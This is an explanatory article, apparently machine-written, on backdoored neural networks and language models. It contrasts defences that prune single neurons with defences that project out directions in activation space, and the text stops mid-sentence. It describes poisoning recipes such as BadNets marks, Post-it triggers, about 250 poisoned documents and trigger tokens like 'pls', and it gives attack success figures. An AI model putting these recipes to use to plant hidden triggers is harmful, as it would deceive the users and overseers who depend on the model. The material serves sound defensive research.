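# Locating backdoor triggers in neural networks: single neurons versus directions in activation space

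## Backdoors, neurons and activation directions

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training or by altering the finished weights. A backdoored (or trojaned) network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the output the attacker wants when an input contains the trigger, a pattern or rule the attacker chose in advance. The risk arises largely because people rent training from a service, adapt downloaded models, or train on text and images from the public web, all of which give strangers a chance to interfere.

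A defender who suspects that a network has a backdoor wants to find the part that responds to the trigger and disable it without damaging the rest. Pruning methods search for individual neurons and set them to zero. Projection methods search for a direction in activation space and remove the component of the activations along it. The two approaches sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about whether the backdoor in a given network is localized.

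### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) picked training images at random, added copies with a small mark and the labels they wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. For handwritten digits, the mark was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, in a corner that is otherwise always dark. They tried the single-pixel attack on all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of the marked images.

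The same researchers then poisoned a detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the poisoned data, so a buyer who tested it only on clean images would have had no reason to reject it. It also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office that had a Post-it note on it.

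Text allows more kinds of trigger. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), the earliest attacks on language models inserted an odd string such as "cf". The triggers in *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately poisoned language models, include the token "pls" at both ends of a prompt, the name "Joe Biden", and Gen-Z phrasing. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) treats a trigger as any function that turns a clean prompt into a triggered one, which covers styles and sentence structures as well as fixed phrases. Poison can enter during pretraining, instruction tuning or training on human feedback, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) adds another route, the examples that a user puts in the prompt.

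An attacker needs surprisingly little poisoned data to implant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document held up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough, though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

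### Measuring an attack and a repair

Three metrics describe a backdoored classifier and any attempt to repair it. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output. Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the classifier labels correctly after a repair. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, calls this robust accuracy.

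In a hypothetical ten-class image classifier, an attacker wants every triggered image labelled "frog". A tester has 1,000 clean images and 1,000 triggered images. None of the triggered images shows a frog, because "frog" would then be both the correct label and the attacker's label.

| | Clean images, correct label | Triggered images, "frog" | Triggered images, correct label | Triggered images, another wrong label |
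|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 930 | 970 | 25 | 5 |
| After repair A | 920 | 50 | 890 | 60 |
| After repair B | 920 | 50 | 400 | 550 |

Both repairs cut the ASR from 97% to 5% and lower clean accuracy by one point, but recovered accuracy is 89% after repair A and 40% after repair B. After repair B, the network rarely labels triggered images "frog", but it gives more than half of them some other wrong label. ASR and recovered accuracy add up to at most 100%, because no image can receive both the attacker's label and the correct one. The shortfall is the share of triggered images that get another wrong label. Wu and colleagues found that this shortfall tended to grow with the number of classes, and was smallest on a ten-class dataset and largest on one with 200.

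Generated text has no single correct label, so researchers adapt how they measure attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues defined ASR as the share of triggered outputs that switched to German, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in English. They also tested phrases that resembled the trigger to see how precisely the model had learned it.

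### Activations, neurons and directions

A network processes its input in layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies the numbers that it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes each result separately through a nonlinear function:

$$a_i = \phi(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i).$$

A common choice of $\phi$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output $a_i$ is the layer's activation vector. If it has $d$ entries, it is a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector. In a convolutional image network, a neuron is usually one channel, meaning the outputs of one filter at every position in the image. The neuron basis is the coordinate system in which each axis is one neuron.

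A direction is a unit vector $u$ in the same space. To read how much of an activation $h$ lies along it, one takes a weighted sum over the neurons:

$$h \cdot u = h_1u_1 + h_2u_2 + \dots + h_du_d.$$

If $u$ has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, the sum is a single neuron's activation. So every neuron corresponds to a direction, but most directions combine many neurons.

Directions matter because networks seem to use them to represent features, which are properties of the input such as a curve, a colour or the language of a sentence. On this hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" produces a vector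 close to "queen". The paper also gives a reason to expect features to lie along directions, which is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum and can pick up such a feature in one step. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that some interpretable features do not fit the hypothesis because their geometry is more complicated than one line.

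The presence of a trigger is also a property of the input, so it may have a direction too. The trigger shift is the activation of a triggered input minus the activation of the same input without the trigger. The backdoor direction at a layer is the average of this shift over many inputs, scaled to unit length. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) both estimate it in essentially this way, which requires knowing the trigger. This calculation gives a direction unless the shifts cancel exactly, so obtaining one proves little by itself. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that a feature is readable from activations from the stronger claim that the network uses it. Supporting the second claim takes an intervention.

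### A feature on the diagonal

The activations of a layer with two neurons can be plotted as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. If the trigger always raises both activations by 3, an image that gives (4, 2) without the trigger gives (7, 5) with it. The trigger shift is then (3, 3), and the backdoor direction is the diagonal, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons respond equally to the trigger, so neither can be singled out as the backdoor neuron.

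In this example, the layer can also represent something useful along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, as the difference between the two neurons. That difference is 2 with or without the trigger. Setting the first neuron to zero turns the two activations into (0, 2) and (0, 5), which loses the useful information while the trigger still makes a difference of 3. Setting both neurons to zero removes the trigger's effect along with everything else. Subtracting the component along the backdoor direction takes both activations to (1, −1), which removes the trigger's effect and keeps the useful difference of 2. However, a clean image also loses whatever it had along the backdoor direction.

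Shi and colleagues use a similar picture to show that neurons that respond to several features (polysemantic neurons) can result from the choice of coordinates alone. If two features lie along the two neuron axes and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, however, and rotating them back recovers the original features.

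### Superposition

Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition that requires both overlapping directions and a decoder that can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The two features on the diagonals above do not overlap, so they are not in superposition, even though both neurons help represent both features. In a 2023 note, Anthropic makes a related distinction between composition and superposition, two ideas it thinks the term "distributed representations" conflates.

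In the standard demonstration, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained a small toy model to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When most features were present in most inputs, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

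Overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's value. Features that are rarely present are seldom active at the same time, and a ReLU with a suitable threshold can filter out small false readings. The scheme fails when too many features are active together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show this with red, green and blue at equal angles in a plane, where a dark red and a salmon pink land on the same point.

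The toy models show that trained networks can store features in overlapping directions, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this generalises to real networks. Overlap matters to a defender because removing a backdoor direction also removes part of every feature that is not perpendicular to it. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that in language models the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions behind refusals of harmful requests, and that simply deleting it weakened those refusals.

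### When the neuron axes are special

Even if features are directions, it can make sense to look for them in single neurons, depending on the layer. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and argue that it encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Convolutional layers have a privileged basis, and so do the layers inside a transformer (the architecture of current language models) that apply a nonlinearity to each coordinate.

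In the transformer's residual stream, by contrast, a feature should not align with any particular coordinate. Every layer reads from and adds to this running vector through full weight matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in those matrices, and get the same outputs with entirely different coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) estimate that a feature would then put about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size on each coordinate, which is under 3% for the 1,280-dimensional stream they studied.

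In that 200-million-parameter model, the residual stream at a typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates with extreme values, which an arbitrary choice of axes would not produce. When the researchers trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream and the models learned just as well. So the network does not need special axes there, but ordinary training creates some anyway. Elhage and colleagues suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates one coordinate at a time, but they do not claim to have settled the question. There is less reason to search neuron by neuron in the residual stream than after a ReLU, but such a search could still find something.

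### Three places a backdoor could be

A trigger may act through only a few neurons in a layer, say five of 512. Gu and colleagues found something like this in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present. When the attackers multiplied these neurons' input weights by 20 before a user retrained the final layers on Swedish signs, the retrained network's accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the change. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 68.3%. The neurons clearly mattered, but the researchers identified them from activation maps averaged over many images, which could hide shifts that differ from one image to the next.

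The trigger may instead move hundreds of neurons a little, always in the same proportions. No single neuron stands out, but one direction describes the whole change, like the diagonal in the two-neuron picture. Describing the change may take a few directions if, for instance, the trigger acts somewhat differently on different classes of image.

A backdoor trigger may shift the activations of hundreds of neurons in proportions that vary widely from input to input. Describing the shifts then takes many directions, and the average shift is a poor approximation of the shift on any particular input. A defender who removes only the average direction would leave most of the change in place.

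The number of neurons a shift affects and the number of directions needed to describe the shifts are measured separately, and a backdoor can score high on one and low on the other. Pruning depends on the number of neurons. If the trigger moves all 512 neurons along one line, a defender who prunes will have to destroy much of the layer before the ASR falls, and may conclude that the backdoor is everywhere. A defender who projects out that line may remove the backdoor with little other damage and conclude that it was in one place. Conversely, if five neurons respond in a different combination for each input, pruning all five removes the trigger's effect, while projecting out the average direction leaves part of it. The question is why two reasonable methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, and which features of the network or the methods decide the outcome.

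## How one direction can occupy many neurons

When a trigger shifts a layer's activations along a single direction, a short calculation shows how much of the trigger's effect remains after pruning and after projection.

### What each repair leaves in place

Suppose an input has activation $h$ at some layer, and adding the trigger changes it to $h + av$, where $v$ is a unit vector and $a$ is the size of the shift. This form follows from the hypothesis that features are directions. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), two inputs that differ mainly in one feature should have activations that differ by roughly a multiple of that feature's direction. Defenders have to estimate $v$, which the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* does separately at each layer.

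Later parts of the network read the layer through weighted sums such as $w \cdot h$. Just before a classifier's output, for instance, $w$ could be the weights for the attacker's label minus the weights for the correct label, so that $w \cdot h$ measures how far the attacker's label is ahead. The trigger changes this reading by

$$w\cdot(h+av) - w\cdot h = a\sum_i w_i v_i.$$

Neuron $i$ contributes $a w_i v_i$, so it affects the backdoor only if the trigger moves it and the later layer gives it nonzero weight. If $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, $w = (0, 1)$ and the shift $a$ is 10, the first neuron moves by 8 but contributes 0, and the second moves by 6 and contributes 6. A contribution can also be negative, and pruning such a neuron makes the backdoor stronger.

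Pruning a set $S$ of neurons sets them to zero on clean and triggered inputs alike. The trigger's remaining effect is the sum over the neurons that the defender kept:

$$a\sum_{i\notin S} w_i v_i.$$

Projection multiplies the activation by $I - vv^\top$, which subtracts its component along $v$:

$$(I - vv^\top)(h + av) = h - (v\cdot h)v + av - av = (I - vv^\top)h.$$

The triggered activation is now identical to the clean one, so any readout of this layer gives the same value for both, whatever its weights. This result requires the shift to lie exactly along $v$ for that input and the trigger to have no other route to the output. Any part of the shift outside $v$ that $w$ reads still has an effect.

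Pruning is a kind of projection, because zeroing a neuron removes the component along that neuron's axis. Pruning 50 neurons removes 50 directions, all of them neuron axes, while projecting out $v$ removes a single direction that doesn't have to be a neuron axis.

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of sum to backdoored language models, using learned directions instead of neurons. They found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. In a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT that had learned to misclassify news stories, the trigger and the poisoned weights together raised the attacker's label by 15 to 27 points relative to the correct one, depending on the trigger. In a clean model, the trigger raised it by at most 0.7 points.

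One direction in their results shows a limit of zeroing activations. Its average activation was 15.6 in the clean model on clean inputs and 0.0 in the backdoored model on triggered inputs, and this drop accounted for 5.47 points of the attacker's gain. Setting the activation to zero on every input would remove the difference between clean and triggered inputs, but only by pushing clean inputs towards the attacker's label as well.

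### A layer of 512 neurons

The image classifier ResNet-18 has 512 neurons in the layer that feeds its output, so 512 is a realistic width for an example. Let $v$ have a weight of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044, on every neuron, and let the later layer read this direction, so that $w = v$. A shift of 10 along $v$ moves each neuron by 0.44 but raises the reading by 10. Suppose the correct label normally leads by 5, so the attack succeeds when the trigger adds more than 5 to the reading.

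Pruning 51 neurons, a tenth of the layer, reduces the effect from 10 to $10 \times 461/512$, or about 9.0. Reducing it to 5 requires pruning 256 neurons, which also removes, on average, half the squared length of a clean feature that points in a random direction. Projecting out $v$ removes the whole effect and, on average, 1/512 of such a feature's squared length, or about 0.2%.

A random direction in $d$ dimensions has on average $r/d$ of its squared length inside any given $r$-dimensional subspace. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) applies this to backdoored adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people download to customise a language model. In the smallest model studied, a typical adapter matrix could write only within an 8-dimensional subspace of the 896-dimensional space, so a random direction had on average about 0.9% of its squared length there. Projecting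 out random directions left the backdoor fully working.

Two simplifications here make the defences look better than they are. First, the calculation holds the correct label's lead at 5, but pruning also removes evidence for the correct label. If that evidence is spread as evenly as the trigger's effect, pruning half the neurons halves both, and the trigger's effect still exceeds the lead. Second, the 0.2% figure is an average over random directions. A clean feature whose direction has a cosine of 0.6 with $v$ loses 36% of its squared length when $v$ is projected out.

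The result changes sharply if a few neurons carry more of the shift. If five neurons hold half of $v$'s squared length and the remaining 507 share the other half equally, pruning those five reduces the effect to 5 and removes about 1% of an average clean feature. Pruning is then a reasonable repair, although the trigger still moves all 512 neurons and projecting out $v$ still removes the whole effect.

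### Counting the neurons in a direction

The participation ratio measures how many neurons share a direction. For a unit vector $v$ it is

$$\mathrm{PR}(v) = \frac{1}{\sum_i v_i^4}.$$

The squares $v_i^2$ add up to 1, so each can be treated as that neuron's share of the direction. The participation ratio is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 for a direction along one neuron and $k$ for a direction spread evenly over $k$ neurons, so the maximum in the example is 512. In the mixed case, the five large neurons have shares of 0.1 each, and the participation ratio is about 20.

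| Backdoor direction | Participation ratio | Neurons to prune before the effect falls to 5 | Average clean feature lost by pruning | Average clean feature lost by projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Half in five neurons | about 20 | 5 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Random direction | about 170 | about 64 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Even over all neurons | 512 | 256 | 50% | 0.2% |

The table assumes that $w = v$ and that the defender prunes the neurons with the largest contributions first. Its third row gives a baseline for real measurements. A random direction in 512 dimensions has unequal weights across neurons, so its participation ratio is typically about a third of the maximum, or about 170. A backdoor direction with that score is no more concentrated than a random one. The ratio also ignores $w$, so it can only suggest how hard pruning will be. If later layers use just three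 of the neurons that the trigger moves, pruning those three is enough, even if the trigger moves many others.

The measure comes from physics, and its formula varies. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) inverts the sum of squared shares, as here, to count the frequencies that a small network uses. *Information Flow in Interaction Networks* (2011) instead divides the square of the summed absolute values by the sum of squares. The two formulas give the same result for a single neuron and for an even spread, but for the mixed direction the first gives 20 and the second gives about 306, because the second gives far more weight to the 507 small entries. Participation ratios from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same formula.

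### Counting the directions in a shift

Finding out whether one direction is enough to describe a trigger takes the trigger shifts of many inputs. Call these shifts $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ and form their second-moment matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\delta_n\delta_n^\top.$$

The eigenvectors of $M$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the average squared length of the shifts along one of them. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the number of directions that describe the shifts exactly. Noise makes almost every eigenvalue in a real network slightly larger than zero, however, so a softer count is more useful. The dimension of the trigger shift is the participation ratio of the eigenvalues:

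$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

*Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, describes a ten-dimensional signal with 95% of its variance in two dimensions. If those two share the 95% equally and the other eight share the rest equally, $D$ is about 2.2. $D$ can't exceed the number of inputs in the sample, $N$, so a small sample can make a complicated trigger look simple.

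Researchers often subtract the mean before they compute this kind of ratio. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) does this with embeddings (vectors that represent pieces of text) to measure how much they vary around their shared mean, which would otherwise dominate the result. For a trigger, the goal is to measure the shared mean itself. If every input shifts by exactly $10v$, then $M$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, 100, and the dimension is 1. Subtracting the mean would leave a matrix of zeros, as if the trigger did nothing.

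A little noise makes the error worse. If each of the 512 neurons has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then with enough inputs the uncentred dimension is 1.1, which correctly reflects a strong shift in one direction. The centred dimension is 512, because only the noise is left. Centring does less harm when the shifts share a direction but differ in size, since the variation in size still lies along $v$. Fu and Gao centre their trigger differences before finding the main direction, so their method depends on the size of the shift varying between prompts and triggers.

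The diagonal of $M$ gives a matching count of neurons. The entry $M_{ii}$ is the average squared change in neuron $i$, and replacing the eigenvalues in the same formula with these entries gives the spread across neurons, $P$. If all the shifts lie along $v$, then $P = 1/\sum_i v_i^4$. The eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum, so $D$ and $P$ have the same numerator. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries in $M$, including those off the diagonal, so the denominator of $D$ is at least as large as that of $P$. Therefore $D \leq P$.

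A trigger that changes few neurons therefore needs few directions, and one confined to five neurons needs at most five. But a single direction can involve many neurons, as in the example's even shift, which has a spread of 512 and a dimension of 1.

Rotating the axes can also change the spread without changing the dimension. As with the residual stream, rotating the activations and the later weights together leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A rotation $R$ turns the direction $v$ into $Rv$, which could lie along a single neuron, so the spread can fall from 512 to 1. The second-moment matrix becomes $RMR^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues as $M$, so the dimension stays the same.

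Rotating one part of a model without rotating the later weights to match can change the model's behavior. Fu and Gao tested this with an adapter trained on harmless data that made a model harder to poison. After two passes over five poisoned examples, the ASR was 41.7%. When they applied a random rotation to the adapter's output and left the rest of the model unchanged, the same poisoning gave an ASR of 100%. The rotation preserved the sizes of the weight changes, including every singular value, to within rounding error. The effect of a weight change therefore depends on where its directions point relative to the other weights, which its size and dimension don't measure.

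### From one layer to the next

A neuron in the next layer can compute the component along $v$ in one step, so a backdoor can be spread across many neurons in one layer and concentrated in a single neuron in the next. In the 512-neuron example, suppose the component along $v$ is between −3 and 3 for clean inputs and between 7 and 13 for triggered inputs. A neuron with input weights $v$, a bias of −5 and a ReLU outputs 0 on every clean input and between 2 and 8 on every triggered one. If no other neuron in its layer depends on this component, the backdoor occupies 512 neurons in the first layer and one in the next. Pruning that neuron removes the backdoor without changing the network's output on clean inputs. If the neuron is left in place, its outgoing weights can pass the signal to hundreds of neurons in the following layer.

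The number of directions can also change between layers, because a ReLU's effect on a shift depends on the starting point. Suppose a constant shift of (3, 3) is added to two neurons before the ReLU. An input at (4, 2) moves to (7, 5), so the shift after the ReLU is still (3, 3). An input at (−2, 1) moves to (1, 4), but without the shift the ReLU would have turned the −2 into 0, so the shift after the ReLU is (1, 3). For an input at (−5, 1), it is (0, 3). A shift along one direction before the ReLU therefore produces shifts that span two dimensions after it.

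*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a change of this kind in a trained language model with a backdoor that makes it continue English text in French. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's words at its last token, and the middle layers carry the resulting signal in directions perpendicular to the one that normally distinguishes languages. The last layer then turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Probes for the text's language classified it as English throughout the middle layers, even though the model needed the signal in those layers to switch to French.

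In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for single directions that could switch an 8-billion-parameter model from English to French without the trigger. Adding the best direction at layer 15 made the model continue 95% of English prompts in French. The best direction at layer 26 did so for 28%.

The vision transformers in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* show a similar change with depth. In the early layers, different image patches represent different parts of the trigger, with no feature shared among them. The direction begins to control the summary token, which the classifier uses for its decision, over two or three layers whose position depends on the attack.

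A direction from one layer may be of little use in another. Fu and Gao estimated a separate direction for each weight matrix that an adapter modified, and removing each matrix's own direction cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero. Using one shared direction for all matrices with the same output size cut it only to 24.2%. The shared directions had cosines of about 0.08 to 0.14 with the individual ones, so removing them left at least 98% of the squared trigger shift. A defender who tried only shared directions could have wrongly concluded that the backdoor needed many directions in every matrix.

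### Spread and superposition

A feature can be spread across many neurons without being in superposition, and it can be in superposition without being spread across many neurons. Shi and colleagues use the definition of superposition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), which requires overlapping directions and recoverable values. A definition by Stevinson and colleagues also requires more features than dimensions. The 2022 definition by Elhage and colleagues instead requires that at least one feature direction be a combination of the others. If a 512-neuron layer contains only two features, both recoverable and at 80 degrees to each other, they are in superposition only under the first definition.

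All three definitions depend on feature directions, not the neuron axes, so the 45-degree rotation of two features has a counterpart in a full-sized layer. If each of 512 features starts with its own neuron, a rotation can give every feature a weight of either $1/\sqrt{512}$ or $-1/\sqrt{512}$ on every neuron, because 512 is a power of two. Each feature then has a participation ratio of 512, and each neuron responds to all 512 features. The directions are still perpendicular, so there is no superposition. Examining the neurons one at a time would nevertheless show the same kind of mixing as in a layer with thousands of overlapping features.

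A feature can also be in superposition while occupying a single neuron. In the colour example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, red lies along the first neuron's axis, but green and blue both overlap with it. Features can share a neuron even when the layer has enough neurons for each to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe toy models in which random starting weights produced this arrangement and training preserved it. As evidence that a layer holds more features than neurons, they consider a count of recoverable features stronger than the presence of shared neurons.

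Researchers can also measure overlap directly when they know the feature directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations, finds each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, then averages these values. The rotated code above would score zero. In a trained network, researchers must estimate the directions, and errors in the estimates can make overlap appear where there is none or hide overlap that exists.

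Having more features than dimensions also sets a minimum on how much projecting out one feature damages the others, on average. In the rotated code, projecting out one feature leaves the other 511 untouched. With 1,024 unit directions in 512 dimensions, a bound that Shi and colleagues give implies that each direction's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 1 on average. Projecting out one direction therefore removes, on average, at least one whole feature's squared length in total from the other 1,023 features.

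If the overlaps were all equal, each feature would lose only about 0.1%, but training may not distribute them evenly. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, and found that words that often occurred together had overlapping directions. For example, "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". They did not study backdoors, but a typical poisoned dataset always pairs the trigger with the attacker's label. If the same tendency holds there, the backdoor direction may overlap most with the features of the attacker's chosen class, and projection would harm clean images of that class most.

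## How pruning defences find backdoor neurons

Ideally, a defender would decide which neurons to prune first by ranking them by their contribution to the trigger's effect, $aw_iv_i$. Calculating this contribution requires comparing triggered inputs with clean ones, but defenders rarely have the trigger. They usually have the network and perhaps a few hundred clean images. Each pruning method therefore measures some other property of a neuron and treats it as a sign that the neuron contributes to the backdoor.

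### Neurons that stay idle on clean inputs

Gu and colleagues had noticed neurons in their traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, turned this observation into a defence. The defender runs $N$ clean inputs through the network and records each neuron's average activation:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_i(x_n).$$

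The defender prunes neurons one at a time, starting with the one that has the smallest average activation on clean data, and stops when accuracy on clean validation data falls below a chosen limit. The method needs clean data but does not need the trigger. It assumes that a backdoor neuron is dormant on clean inputs, meaning its output after the ReLU is zero or close to zero.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a face recogniser triggered by sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a Post-it note. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, where they expected pruning to change the network's behaviour most, and stopped once clean accuracy dropped by more than 4%. Pruning alone cut the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

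The traffic-sign figure uses a different definition of ASR. The goal of that attack was any wrong label, so the researchers defined ASR as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean signs. An ASR of 35% therefore means that accuracy on triggered signs had recovered to 65% of accuracy on clean signs.

In all three networks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing, and the high percentages don't mean that the backdoor occupied most of the layer. The score does not distinguish unused neurons from backdoor neurons, because both have average activations near zero on clean inputs.

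The same paper showed that an attacker can defeat the rule by training the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs already use, which leaves the idle neurons as decoys. On a face recogniser with this kind of backdoor, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR). For speech, pruning until the ASR fell to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor.

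Liu and colleagues therefore added a second step, fine-tuning, which is a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning changes the weights of neurons that the backdoor shares with clean inputs, which pruning misses. Pruning is still needed because clean training doesn't update neurons that output zero on every clean input, so fine-tuning alone can leave an ordinary backdoor in place. With both steps, the attack success rate of the evasive attack was 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs.

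### Neurons that can set off the backdoor by themselves

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for neurons that could produce the attacker's label without any trigger. They changed each neuron's input weights and bias by a small percentage, so that its output became

$$h_k = \phi\big((1+\delta_k)\,w_k\cdot h_{\text{prev}} + (1+\xi_k)\,b_k\big),$$

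where $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous layer's activation. Every $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ had to stay between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Within that limit, they searched for the changes to all neurons together that most increased the network's error on clean images.

Wu and Wang tried this on three copies of ResNet-18, one clean and two backdoored. At the same limit, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and in most of those errors they predicted the attacker's label. Wu and Wang suggest this happens because a backdoor neuron is inactive on clean inputs but easy to activate. For example, a neuron with a weighted input of 1.0 and a bias of −1.1 outputs zero after a ReLU. Raising its weights by 40% and shrinking its bias by 40% makes it output 1.4 − 0.66 = 0.74.

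Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to choose what to prune. It gives every neuron a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its input weights, and looks for the masks that solve

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the error on clean images and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights by that neuron's number. The first term keeps the network accurate, and the second favours masks that leave the network hard to disrupt. The defender then prunes every neuron whose mask ends below a threshold, which Wu and Wang set at 0.2. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there were few masks to learn and 500 clean images were enough.

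Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 96.44 percentage points and accuracy on clean images by an average of 1.47 points. The ASR fell below 1% for five of the six attacks.

The search must be neither too weak nor too strong. Against a trigger blended into the whole image, a one-step search with $\epsilon = 0.4$ pruned 233 neurons and left an ASR of 0.46%, while a ten-step search with the same limit pruned 296 and left 31.34%. Wu and Wang argue that a strong search makes so many neurons look suspicious that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. The number of neurons a defender prunes is therefore a poor measure of how many the backdoor uses.

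The choice of layer mattered even more in a small network for handwritten digits. Pruning two neurons in its second layer cut the ASR to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. For the same backdoor, pruning 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left a higher ASR, 4.42%, and a lower clean accuracy, 92.48%.

### Neurons that react strongly to small changes in the image

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, began with the quantity that a defender would measure if the trigger were known. They call it the trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel $k$ of a layer,

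$$\mathrm{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\lVert F_k(x_n) - F_k(x_n')\big\rVert_2,$$

where $F_k(x_n)$ is the channel's output on a clean image and $F_k(x_n')$ is its output on the same image with the trigger. A channel scores highly if the trigger changes its output a lot, whether up or down. When the researchers computed TAC in a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels in some layers had far higher scores than the rest.

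Their defence, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), estimates from the weights alone which channels will have a high TAC. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If a small mark on an image greatly changes a channel's output, that channel must have a large Lipschitz constant. The exact constant is hard to compute, but it has an upper bound:

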